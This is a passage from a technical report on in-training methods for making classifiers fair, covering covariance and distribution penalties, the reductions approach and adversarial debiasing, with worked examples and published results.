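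−c ≤ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ ≤ c,

where the developer chooses c. With two groups, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average distances, where p is one group's share of the population. Setting c to zero therefore makes the average distances equal. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) proves a related link between covariance and a relaxed form of demographic parity, in terms of the influence of individual training examples.

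For a linear model, the constraint is linear in the weights, so training a logistic regression or support vector machine remains a convex problem that standard software can solve.

Zafar and colleagues tested this on the Adult data and on records of 41,188 bank clients, with age as the protected attribute. Tighter limits on covariance brought selection rates closer together, and the rates were nearly equal when the covariance was zero. In the bank data, the models closed the gap only by selecting fewer people from the favoured group. A second version therefore minimises the covariance while capping the increase in training loss. It can also forbid the model from rejecting specified people whom the ordinary model accepted. Adding this rule made the models less accurate at the same ratio of selection rates.

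The paper acknowledges that the link between covariance and selection rates is only empirical. A counterexample is easy to construct with five applicants in each group.

| | Signed distances | Average distance | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 1, 1, 1, −4 | 0 | 80% |
| Group B | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 20% |

The covariance is zero, but the gap is 60 percentage points. One applicant far below the boundary cancels out four just above it. A model can therefore satisfy the constraint by moving a few people further from the boundary without changing any decisions.

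Other substitutes fail on the same ten people. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes one that replaces each decision with min(0, d), so that only refused applicants count. The average of these values is −0.8 in both groups, so the substitute shows no disparity. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) calls a convex relaxation of this kind "fairly weak" and adds a constraint that matches the two groups' spread as well as their averages. This constraint does not help here, because the variance is 4 in both groups.

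The relaxed constraint can also rule out a model that is already fair. If group A's distances are 3 and −1 and group B's are 1 and −3, the model approves half of each group, but the average distances differ, at 1 and −1. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that a model can satisfy many of the relaxations in the literature and still be surprisingly unfair. A developer who uses one has to measure the actual selection rates afterwards.

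### Penalties on the distance between score distributions

A stricter substitute compares the groups' whole score distributions. The developer then minimises

prediction loss + λ × D(P₀, P₁),

where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of scores in the two groups, D is a measure of the distance between them, and λ sets how much the distance counts. For equal opportunity, the distributions cover only people with Y = 1.

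Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, survey the choices for D. The simplest is the difference in average scores, which has the same weakness as the covariance. Others measure the statistical dependence between score and group, for example by their mutual information, and adversarial debiasing pursues the same goal with a second model. Liu and colleagues propose the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence,

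D = −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)],

where p and q are the two groups' score densities. It is zero only if the densities are identical, so it would detect the difference between the two groups of five above. In practice, the developer estimates it by comparing pairs of people within and between the groups.

In experiments on four tabular datasets and one image dataset, Liu and colleagues report that their penalty produced smaller gaps in selection rates and true positive rates than earlier penalties, with competitive accuracy. One of their theoretical arguments, which is weaker, rests on a proof that for normal distributions the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence therefore guarantees a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse, so the inequality is no reason to expect the new penalty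 to produce fairer models.

In all these penalties, the weight λ does not set a limit on the gap, so the developer has to train with several values and measure the gap each one produces. Matching whole distributions also amounts to strong demographic parity, which may restrict the model more than a single decision requires.

### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) constrains the real selection and error rates. It reduces the constrained problem to a series of ordinary ones that existing software can solve.

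The first step is to write the criterion as a set of linear inequalities, Mμ ≤ c. The vector μ lists averages of the model's decisions within fixed sets of people. For demographic parity with two groups, these are the selection rates of group A, group B and everyone together. For the lender, μ = (0.80, 0.50, 0.65). Each row of the matrix M subtracts the overall rate from a group's rate, or the reverse:

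- group A − overall = 0.15
- overall − group A = −0.15
- group B − overall = −0.15
- overall − group B = 0.15

Exact parity sets every entry of c to zero, so the lender violates the first and last inequalities. Each group's rate is compared with the overall rate, so an allowance of 0.02 permits a gap of up to 0.04 between the groups. Equalized odds applies the same inequalities separately to people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0.

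Predictive parity and calibration don't fit this form. Each average must be over a set of people that doesn't depend on the model, but positive predictive value is an average over the people the model approves.

The second step is to allow randomized classifiers. Let Q be a probability distribution over the models in the family. To make a decision, the lender draws a model h from Q and applies it. The error and selection rates of Q are weighted averages of those of the individual models, so both are linear in Q. This makes the problem convex, even though the decisions are still step functions. The goal is to minimise err(Q) subject to Mμ(Q) ≤ c.

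The third step gives each constraint k a price, λₖ ≥ 0, and combines everything in the Lagrangian

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (Mμ(Q) − c)ₖ.

Agarwal and colleagues treat training under fairness constraints as a game between two players. One chooses a randomized classifier Q to minimize the Lagrangian L, and the other chooses the Lagrange multipliers, which can total at most B, to maximize it. If B is large enough, Q at equilibrium is the most accurate randomized classifier that satisfies the constraints.

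Each round of the algorithm has two moves. The price-setter keeps a running total θₖ of each constraint's violations, multiplied by a learning rate η, and sets

λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)).

This rule, known as exponentiated gradient, shifts the budget quickly towards the constraints that the models keep violating. The other player then trains the model that is best at the current prices. The prices enter only through the costs of individual decisions. For demographic parity, refusing person i costs 1 if Yᵢ = 1 and nothing otherwise, while approving them costs

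1{Yᵢ = 0} + λ_a/p_a − Σ_b λ_b,

where a is the person's group, p_a is its share of the data, and λ_a is the price of selecting group a too often minus the price of selecting it too rarely. Any learning algorithm that accepts a weight for each example can handle these costs. The example's new label is whichever decision is cheaper, and its weight is the difference between the two costs.

### The lender's rounds

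Suppose the lender's models can use both score and group, with B = 1 and η = 1. The multipliers on the fairness constraints start equal and cancel out, so the first model is the same as one trained without the constraints. Its violations of the constraints then add a penalty for approving people in group A and an equal reward for approving people in group B.

| Round | Surcharge in group A | Selection rates, A / B | Gap in the average so far |
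|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% / 50% | 30 points |
| 2 | 0.12 | 80% / 50% | 30 points |
| 3 | 0.24 | 50% / 50% | 20 points |
| 60 | 0.24 | 50% / 50% | 1 point |

In round 3, each repayer in group A has a weight of about 0.76 and each defaulter about 1.24. Among the 300 people in group A who score 0.6, the 180 repayers together weigh 138 and the 120 defaulters 148, so the new model refuses them all. A surcharge of δ is equivalent to a threshold of (1 + δ)/2 in group A and (1 − δ)/2 in group B, the same thresholds that the Lagrangian derivation produced for post-processing. If the model couldn't use group membership, the same weights would make it rely more on features that distinguish the groups.

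The algorithm outputs the average of the models from all the rounds, so the first two models' share of it shrinks as the rounds continue.

### What the guarantees assume

The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen amount ν by changing strategy. For demographic parity, Agarwal and colleagues prove that this takes at most

16B² ln(2m + 1)/ν²

rounds, where m is the number of groups. On the training data, no constraint then exceeds its allowance by more than (1 + 2ν)/B, provided some classifier meets them all.

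With two groups, B = 10 and ν = 0.1, these bounds allow a violation of up to 12 percentage points after about 258,000 retrainings. Raising B to 100 lowers that limit to 1.2 points but multiplies the maximum number of retrainings by 100. These are worst cases, and actual runs are far shorter.

A further theorem covers people outside the training data. If the model family is not too complex, the classifier's true error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by an amount that typically shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The extra violation of the fairness constraint for a group shrinks only as 1/√n_a, where n_a is the number of examples from that group. For equalized odds, the rate depends on the number of examples with the same group and label, such as repayers in group B.

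The theorems assume that new people come from the same population as the training data, and that a cost-sensitive learning oracle is available, meaning a procedure that always finds the model with the lowest total cost in the family. Finding that model for yes-or-no decisions is generally a hard computational problem, even with linear models, so the experiments used weighted logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which minimise a smooth loss instead. This smooth substitute is less harmful here because the algorithm still measures violations on actual decisions and keeps raising the penalties while a gap remains. It would therefore detect the difference between the two groups of five.

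### Results with two outcomes

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: Adult (48,842 people), COMPAS (7,918), a study of who passes the US bar exam (20,649) and the Dutch census (60,420). They trained on three-quarters of each and varied the allowance from 0.001 to 0.1. On the remaining quarter, the method generally matched or beat Hardt and colleagues' post-processing and two ways of altering the training data. Reweighting the data often left a substantial gap. Post-processing left no statistically detectable gap but sometimes had higher error. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, except in the Dutch data, where error rose the most in relative terms.

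The paper presents these results mainly as graphs. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) gives numerical results for the same algorithm with logistic regression, averaged over ten test sets. It also adds a version of the algorithm that enforces both criteria at once.

| Dataset and constraint | Gap in selection rates | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
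|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 18.5 points | 14.0 points | 83.6% |
| Adult, demographic parity | 1.8 | 26.9 | 81.7% |
| Adult, equalized odds | 9.5 | 4.2 | 82.2% |
| Adult, both | 7.7 | 11.9 | 82.9% |
| COMPAS, none | 17.4 | 10.2 | 67.5% |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 4.1 | 6.1 | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 4.7 | 3.2 | 66.7% |
| COMPAS, both | 6.3 | 3.8 | 67.0% |

On Adult, where base rates differ widely between groups, enforcing demographic parity nearly doubled the equal opportunity gap. Enforcing both criteria gave a compromise that satisfied neither. On COMPAS, each constraint narrowed both gaps, as expected when a model predicts poorly and the criteria are nearly compatible.

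### Using a randomized classifier

A lender that deploys Q has to keep every model to which Q assigns a positive probability and draw one for each decision. As with randomized post-processing, someone who applies twice may get different answers, unless the lender fixes the draw for each person.

Drawing one model from Q at the start and using it for everybody would lose the fairness guarantee. Suppose Q consists of two equally likely models, one that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another that does the reverse. The mixture approves half of each group, but either model alone has a 20-point gap between the groups.

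Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search as a deterministic alternative to the randomized classifier Q. At equilibrium, Q uses only models that are optimal for the final weights on the fairness constraints, so if those weights are known, training once can find one of these models. The developer therefore tries a range of weights, trains one model for each and picks the one with the best tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over only one number, because the adjustment for one group determines the adjustment for the other. Equalized odds requires two. With four groups, these rise to three and six, and the search takes too much computation. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest fairness gaps on the training data, but its results on test data were very close to those of the randomized version.

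### More than two outcomes

Many models choose among several classes, such as low, medium and high admission scores. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended the algorithm to these models by requiring equal rates for every class, so the developer does not have to specify which class is favourable. With two groups and five classes, demographic parity requires 20 inequalities and equalized odds requires 100. In each round, the algorithm gives every training example a weight for each class, then retrains the model using the highest-weighted class as the example's label.

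The table shows their results for logistic regression under demographic parity. The gap is the largest difference between the two groups in the rate of any predicted class.

| Prediction task and protected attribute | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive method, religion | 11.7 points | 7.5 points | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Community crime level, race | 38.2 | 19.3 | 47.4% | 34.3% |
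| Drug use, race | 21.3 | 8.2 | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Law school admission score, gender | 8.3 | 1.8 | 66.6% | 67.3% |
| Obesity level, age | 5.0 | 5.0 | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| Parkinson's severity, age | 21.4 | 5.3 | 47.3% | 48.0% |
| Wine quality, red or white | 11.5 | 5.7 | 45.4% | 45.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in most tasks, but some of these tests were easy. The wine model was right 45.4% of the time, and 45.3% of the wines belong to the most common class, so it did little better than always guessing that class and had little accuracy to lose. In the crime data, where the original gap was largest, halving it lowered accuracy by 13 points. The equalized odds version lowered accuracy by less than three points on the same data, but left a gap of 29.6 points in predicted classes.

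The small gains in accuracy are possible because logistic regression minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes. A constraint can't improve on the best unconstrained model, but logistic regression may not find that model, so reweighting the examples can happen to produce a more accurate classifier.

On a laptop, training took about 10 seconds with either criterion alone and 6 seconds with both, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary model. A fivefold increase is trivial here but not for a large neural network, because each round requires another full training run. Storing all the models for a randomized classifier is also a problem at that size, so Deng, Zhang and colleagues used grid search for their image models in *FIFA* (2022).

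### Constraints that hold only on the training data

Deng and colleagues found that a large network can come much closer to equalized odds on its training data than on new data. They trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the protected attribute. For comparison, they trained logistic regression on the Adult data. The last column shows the results with their remedy.

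| Model | Allowance | Violation, training data | Violation, test data | Test data, with FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 1% | 6.7% | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 5% | 9.5% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 1% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Logistic regression, Adult | 5% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 4.9% |

A network with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly. Like any perfect predictor, it then satisfies equalized odds on that data, so the constraint has no effect on what it learns. Mistakes appear only on new examples, and they tend to be most common in subgroups with little training data.

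FIFA makes the training loss stricter for small subgroups. It subtracts a margin from the score of the correct class, with a larger margin for rarer combinations of group and label, so the network has to score the correct class well above the others on those examples. The improvement is large, but the figures for both methods are probably optimistic because Deng and colleagues chose the settings that performed best on the test data. This may have helped FIFA more, since it has more settings to tune.

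Simple models can also fail to meet the fairness constraint in the population if a group is small. With 100 borrowers who repaid in each group and a true positive rate of 80%, the measured gap in that rate between the groups has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The gap can therefore be zero in the training data but substantial in the population. Checking the constraint on held-out data would reveal overfitting, but the check is equally imprecise if the held-out groups are just as small.

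More data from the same source won't keep a fairness constraint satisfied if the population changes. Suppose the lender's model satisfies demographic parity by approving half of each group, and group B's repayment rate then rises from 44% to 54%, while the score distributions of repayers and defaulters stay the same. The model now approves 54.9% of group B and still 50% of group A. A model trained for equalized odds would keep its equal error rates after this change, because those rates are calculated separately for repayers and defaulters. Its error rates would become unequal if the scores of one group's repayers shifted, for example because a new kind of job made their incomes look less stable.

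A lender can detect a new gap in selection rates as soon as it makes its decisions, provided it still records applicants' groups. A gap in error rates takes longer to find, because the lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

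## Adversarial debiasing

Every penalty in the previous section needs a formula for how strongly the scores depend on group membership. Adversarial debiasing replaces that formula with an adversary, a second model that learns to infer the protected attribute from the output of the main model, the predictor. If the adversary does better than it could without the output, the output carries information about the group, and training adjusts the predictor to remove that information.

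The example lender's scores contain information about group membership. An adversary that guesses group A for a score of 0.8, group B for 0.2 and either group for 0.6 is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% without the score.

Adversarial debiasing draws on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, 2018) adapted the technique to three of the criteria in this report. Their version works with any predictor trained by gradient descent.

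### What the adversary receives

The fairness criterion determines the adversary's inputs and training data. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's output. For equal opportunity, it receives the same input but is trained only on people with Y = 1.

For equalized odds, the adversary receives both the output and the true label. When base rates differ between groups, the label alone gives some information about the group. In the lender's data, guessing group A for every repayer and group B for every defaulter is right 59% of the time. Only the adversary's improvement on this baseline counts against the predictor, because equalized odds allows differences in output between groups that the label explains.

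The output here means the score and not the final decision, because training can't follow the slope of a step function.

### The predictor's update

Let W be the predictor's weights and L_P its loss, and let L_A be the adversary's loss. At each training step, the adversary's weights change in the direction that lowers L_A. The predictor's weights move in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A,

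where both gradients are with respect to W, and proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. The first term lowers the prediction error. The last term raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly. The middle term stops the predictor from helping the adversary by accident.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (0, 1) and α = 1. Without the middle term, the expression is (3, 3), so both weights fall. Lowering the second weight reduces the adversary's loss, which the last term is meant to increase. The projection is (0, 4), and subtracting it gives (3, −1). The first weight now falls and the second rises, so the adversary's loss goes up while the prediction error still goes down, though more slowly.

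The first two terms together are perpendicular to ∇L_A, so for small steps only the last term affects the adversary's loss, and that term can only raise it. However, the projection removes the component along ∇L_A even when that component would have both improved the prediction and raised the adversary's loss.

### A negative weight on the protected attribute

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with artificial data. Each person belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1 with equal probability and has an unobserved ability v, which follows a normal distribution with mean r and variance 1. Two measurements of v, called u and w, each equal v plus independent noise with variance 1. The label is 1 if w is above zero. The predictor receives r and u.

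Ordinary logistic regression gives a score of about σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With a threshold of 0.5, this selects 50% of group 0 and 92% of group 1, although the base rates are 50% and 76%. Deleting r doesn't eliminate the gap in selection rates because u is higher on average in group 1. The best predictor that uses only u would select about 61% and 84%.

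With an adversary that enforces demographic parity, the score becomes about σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The weight on group membership is now negative and exactly cancels the group difference in u, so u − r has the same distribution in both groups and the model selects 76% of each.

This model scores people relative to their own group's average, much as quantile averaging does. Someone in group 1 needs a measurement one unit higher than someone in group 0 to get the same score. The correction therefore requires group membership as an input. A logistic predictor given u alone could satisfy parity only by ignoring u and giving everybody the same score.

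### What the guarantee requires

The adversary's loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to each person's actual group. With no information about a person, the lowest loss it can achieve is the entropy of group membership, H(A), which is 0.693 for two equally large groups. When the adversary is given the output, the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy H(A | Ŷ), which is smaller than H(A) unless the output and the group are independent. For the lender's scores, H(A | Ŷ) is 0.627.

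If even the best possible adversary has a loss of H(A), the output is independent of the group. This gives demographic parity at every threshold, because the adversary receives the whole score. For equalized odds, the same argument uses H(A | Y), the lowest loss possible for an adversary that knows only the label.

The adversary's accuracy is not a safe substitute for its loss, because accuracy can miss a difference between the groups' scores. In the earlier example with 4,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, the selection rates are 80% and 50%, but applicants from group A outnumber those from group B at every score. The adversary's best guess is therefore always A, which is right 80% of the time with or without the scores.

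The guarantee also needs an adversary that can detect any difference between the groups' scores. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear adversary rules out only linear relationships. For example, the two groups of five applicants in the previous section have selection rates of 80% and 20%, but a logistic adversary that receives the signed distances can't do better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the predictor's output ends up being no use to the adversary if both models converge and the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's. At convergence, the adversary's loss can't be higher than if it ignored the output, because otherwise its weights would still be changing. The loss also can't be lower than if the predictor gave everybody the same score, because otherwise the predictor would still be moving towards doing that. These two limits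 are equal, so the output doesn't reduce the adversary's loss.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most neural networks don't meet these conditions. Even simple models can fail to meet them. If a linear predictor passes its signed distance to a logistic adversary, the adversary's loss is convex in the predictor's weights, but the proof requires it to be concave.

The update rule itself can also prevent convergence. Its first two terms are perpendicular to the third, so the whole update is zero only if ∇L_A is zero. The projection is then zero, so ∇L_P must be zero too. But a model that gives up accuracy for fairness is not at a minimum of its prediction loss. With a fixed α and step size, training can't settle at such a model and can at best stay near it.

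### The Adult experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested equalized odds with a logistic regression that predicted whether income exceeded $50,000 in the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The adversary could sharpen the regression's scores into nearly yes-or-no decisions, so it could detect unequal error rates at a threshold of 0.5 even when average scores matched.

Their first attempts got stuck in local minima, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by raising α in proportion to √t, where t is the number of steps so far, while shrinking the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t.

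The table compares one model trained with the adversary and one trained without it. The error rates are from the paper, and the other rows are calculated from its counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
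| Selection rate | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and both error rates became nearly equal between women and men. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, but the test data include only 590 women with high incomes. The gap in false negative rates therefore has a standard error of about two percentage points, and a real gap of that size could easily go undetected.

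The gap in false negatives closed, almost entirely because the model got worse for men, an effect known as levelling down. It missed 222 more high-earning men than before and only two fewer high-earning women. The gap in false positives closed because they rose by 193 among women and fell by 164 among men.

Selection rates still differ by 10 points, which is about the gap that equal error rates imply here, because the base rates differ by 19 points. Predictive values were almost equal before the correction and are now 26 points apart, as expected from Chouldechova's formula. If a lender used this model to find people with high incomes, about three-quarters of the men it selected would have high incomes, but only about half of the women would.

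The method can also handle continuous outputs and protected attributes. Zhang and colleagues applied it to completing analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The protected attribute was the answer's position along a direction that separates words like "he" from words like "she". The closest answers were originally "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". After training with the adversary, they were "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". "Nurse" remained because it is the nearest word to "doctor" in those embeddings regardless of gender.

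### Reoffending predictions

Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018), in *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, applied a simpler version to ProPublica's data, leaving out the projection and minimising the prediction loss minus α times the adversary's loss. The predictor was a neural network with two hidden layers, and the adversary received the predictor's output before it was converted into a probability.

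| | COMPAS | Ordinary network | Network with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in high-risk labels | 18 points | 21 points | 2 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 17 | 15 | 1 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 22 | 27 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The adversary received no labels, so the method targeted demographic parity, but the gaps in error rates nearly disappeared as well. Demographic parity and equal error rates are almost compatible when a model predicts as poorly as this one. The model was slightly less well calibrated than COMPAS, particularly around the threshold of 0.5.

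### Unstable training

These results depend on careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings can quickly make training diverge. The difficulty comes from training two models with opposing objectives. The best update for each model depends on the other, which is also changing, so reducing one loss can increase the other.

Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, a guide to an open-source implementation of the method, lists several ways training can fail. The weights can diverge. The predictor can start giving everybody the same answer and never recover (mode collapse). If the adversary learns much faster than the predictor, the gradients can become too small to be useful.

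The guide's examples show how far the result can be from parity. A run on the Adult data with basic settings predicted an income of $50,000 or less for 97.9% of women and 48.5% of men. That 49-point gap is nearly three times the one in Zhang and colleagues' uncorrected model. A second run used a rising α, a falling learning rate and a rule to stop once the gap was below three points and accuracy was above 80%. It ended without meeting those conditions, predicting the lower income for 74.3% of women and 87.1% of men. The gap was smaller, at 12.7 points, but the model now predicted high incomes for a larger share of women than of men.

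Liu and colleagues also found large variation on the Adult data when they compared their Cauchy–Schwarz penalty with an adversarial method in December 2025.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.6% | 16.5 ± 0.9 points | 8.4 ± 3.2 points |
| Adversarial method | 81.6% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
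| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.0% | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

On average, the adversarial method lost four points of accuracy and did not change the gap in selection rates. The comparison cites a different adversarial technique from Zhang and colleagues', so it does not test their method directly, and Liu and colleagues were promoting their own penalty. Still, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, a developer who trains such a model once cannot know from other people's averages what gap to expect.

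### Google's switch to a correlation penalty

Google researchers ran into the same problem with a real product in 2019. *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, by Beutel, Chen and colleagues, describes a classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product's policy. The system acts against any item whose prediction is above a threshold, so a false positive harms the user responsible for that item.

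Few users had shared their demographic information. The developers could use it for training and testing, but the system had no group data for most users when it made decisions, so it couldn't apply a separate threshold to each group.

The developers compared false positive rates between a sensitive group and everyone else. Among items that complied with the policy, human raters more often judged those from the sensitive group to be close to violating it, so the developers adjusted the comparison for the average rating. The table shows the ratio of the group's false positive rate to everyone else's.

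| Model | Ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
| The same network with an adversary | 1.04 |
| The same network with a correlation penalty | 1.05 |

The adversary nearly closed the gap and also lowered the group's false positive rate. But Beutel and colleagues found adversarial training too unstable to maintain easily in a product. They replaced the adversary with a penalty on the absolute correlation between score and group among items that complied with the policy. The penalty worked almost as well and needed no second model.

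This penalty has the same theoretical weakness as the covariance constraint, since zero correlation doesn't guarantee equal false positive rates. For this product, a stable method with a weaker guarantee was more useful, because the developers could measure the real rates on their data. Replacing the linear model with a better one produced the largest improvement in the table, larger than that of either fairness method. For a second sensitive group, however, the neural network narrowed the gap but raised the false positive rate.

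Correcting the model for one group also did little for the other. With a penalty for the first group only, the second group's ratio fell from 1.37 to 1.31. Adding a penalty for the second group reduced it to 1.11 but did not lower that group's false positive rate.

### An adversary on a hidden layer

The adversary in Google's product received the values in the predictor network's last hidden layer rather than the output the network calculates from them. These values are a representation of the input, a list of numbers that summarises what the network has extracted from it.

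An adversary on the output debiases only that output. If a hidden representation is independent of the group, so is everything computed from it alone, including predictions for future tasks. This would be valuable to an organisation that shares one representation among many users. Achieving this independence is much harder, however, because the adversary has to detect information about the group in hundreds of numbers instead of one. Wadsworth and colleagues tried an adversary on a hidden layer and found it less stable and no more powerful than the one on the output.

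*FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) proves the corresponding guarantee for models that choose among several treatments. Let f₁(h) and f₀(h) be the densities of the hidden values h in the two groups. The best adversary assigns a person to group 1 with probability f₁(h)/(f₁(h) + f₀(h)). Against this adversary, the predictor does best by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between the two densities and is zero only if they are identical. When the densities are identical, every treatment has the same selection rate in both groups.

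The proof assumes that training reaches this global optimum. Because it may not, Chen and colleagues add a covariance penalty on the output. In their experiments, the adversary was only a linear classifier, which can do no better than guessing once the groups' average hidden values match. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how well the method worked in practice.

It worked well on three datasets. On data from an email marketing campaign, the gap between groups in the choice of email was 4.8%, compared with 49.8% for a similar method without a fairness correction. The share of customers who visited the website was almost the same with both methods, at 18.3% and 18.4%. Raising the weight on the covariance penalty narrowed the gap steadily, but raising the weight on the adversary helped only up to 0.05. Beyond that, the gap generally widened again, possibly because stronger adversarial training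 was less stable.

### What a fresh classifier can recover

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether group information is gone when the adversary does no better than guessing. They trained a new classifier, the attacker, on the finished representation.

The experiments used Twitter messages and two tasks: predicting whether a message was positive or negative, and whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were gender, age and race, with dialect as a proxy for race. Both labels and groups were evenly balanced, so random guessing would be right half the time. A gradient reversal layer connected the network to the adversary. This layer passes the hidden values on unchanged, but during training it reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient, so the hidden layer changes in ways that make the adversary worse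 at predicting the protected attribute.

In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy at identifying race fell to 49.0%, which is no better than chance. The attacker, which had the same architecture and learned from the same data, still identified race correctly 56.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 59.7% on messages that were not used in the adversarial training.

| Task and protected attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
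|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but never all of it, even though the adversary's accuracy was close to 50% each time. A likely reason is that the adversary had to learn from a representation that kept changing, while the attacker could train for as long as needed on a fixed one. The adversary's failure therefore shows only that this particular model couldn't extract the information at that point in training.

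The remaining information about group membership can still produce meaningful gaps in selection rates. When two groups are equally large, a classifier that identifies the group with accuracy a can create a gap of 2a − 1. An accuracy of 56.0% allows a gap of 12 percentage points, and 63.1% allows 26.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, giving it more weight and using several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed all the sensitive information. When the adversary's weight was above 5, the network failed to learn its main task. They advise against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information from text.

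This finding is more damaging for shared representations than for a single decision. A hidden layer can contain information about the group that the final output doesn't use. An auditor can check a yes-or-no decision by counting how many people it selects from each group, without training an attacker.

### High-confidence bounds

For shared representations, the useful measure is the largest gap in selection rates that any later model could create. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that puts a statistical bound on this gap. The user chooses the maximum gap, ε, and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ.

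The method, FRG, sets aside part of the data for a final test. It uses the rest to train a representation that is likely to pass, then trains a separate adversary to infer the protected attribute from that representation. The final test treats the adversary's guesses as decisions and measures the gap in selection rates between groups on the data set aside. This is the right gap to measure because, with two groups, the adversary that best separates them also has the largest gap of any model that uses the representation.

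FRG then calculates a confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval is within ε, it releases the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't test a second candidate on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair representation pass by luck.

The size of the test set limits how small ε can be. Suppose the adversary assigns about half of each group to group 1, and the test uses 1,000 people from each group. With δ = 0.1, the upper end of the interval is about 3.7 percentage points above the measured gap. A representation with a measured gap of two points could pass with ε = 0.06 but not with ε = 0.05.

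Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on income and health data, training each one 20 times with δ = 0.1. FRG stayed within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a representation at least 90% of the time. The other methods either broke the limit more often or predicted less accurately. Several, including one based on adversarial training, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

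The guarantee assumes that future people come from the same population as the data and that the sample is large enough for a t-test. It also assumes the best possible adversary, which FRG can only approximate. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the test data, but not for a weak adversary. If someone later trains a better classifier on the representation, the gap could exceed ε more often than δ allows. Some mathematical upper bounds don't depend on training an adversary, but Luo and colleagues found them too loose to be practical.

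## Whether correction after training is enough

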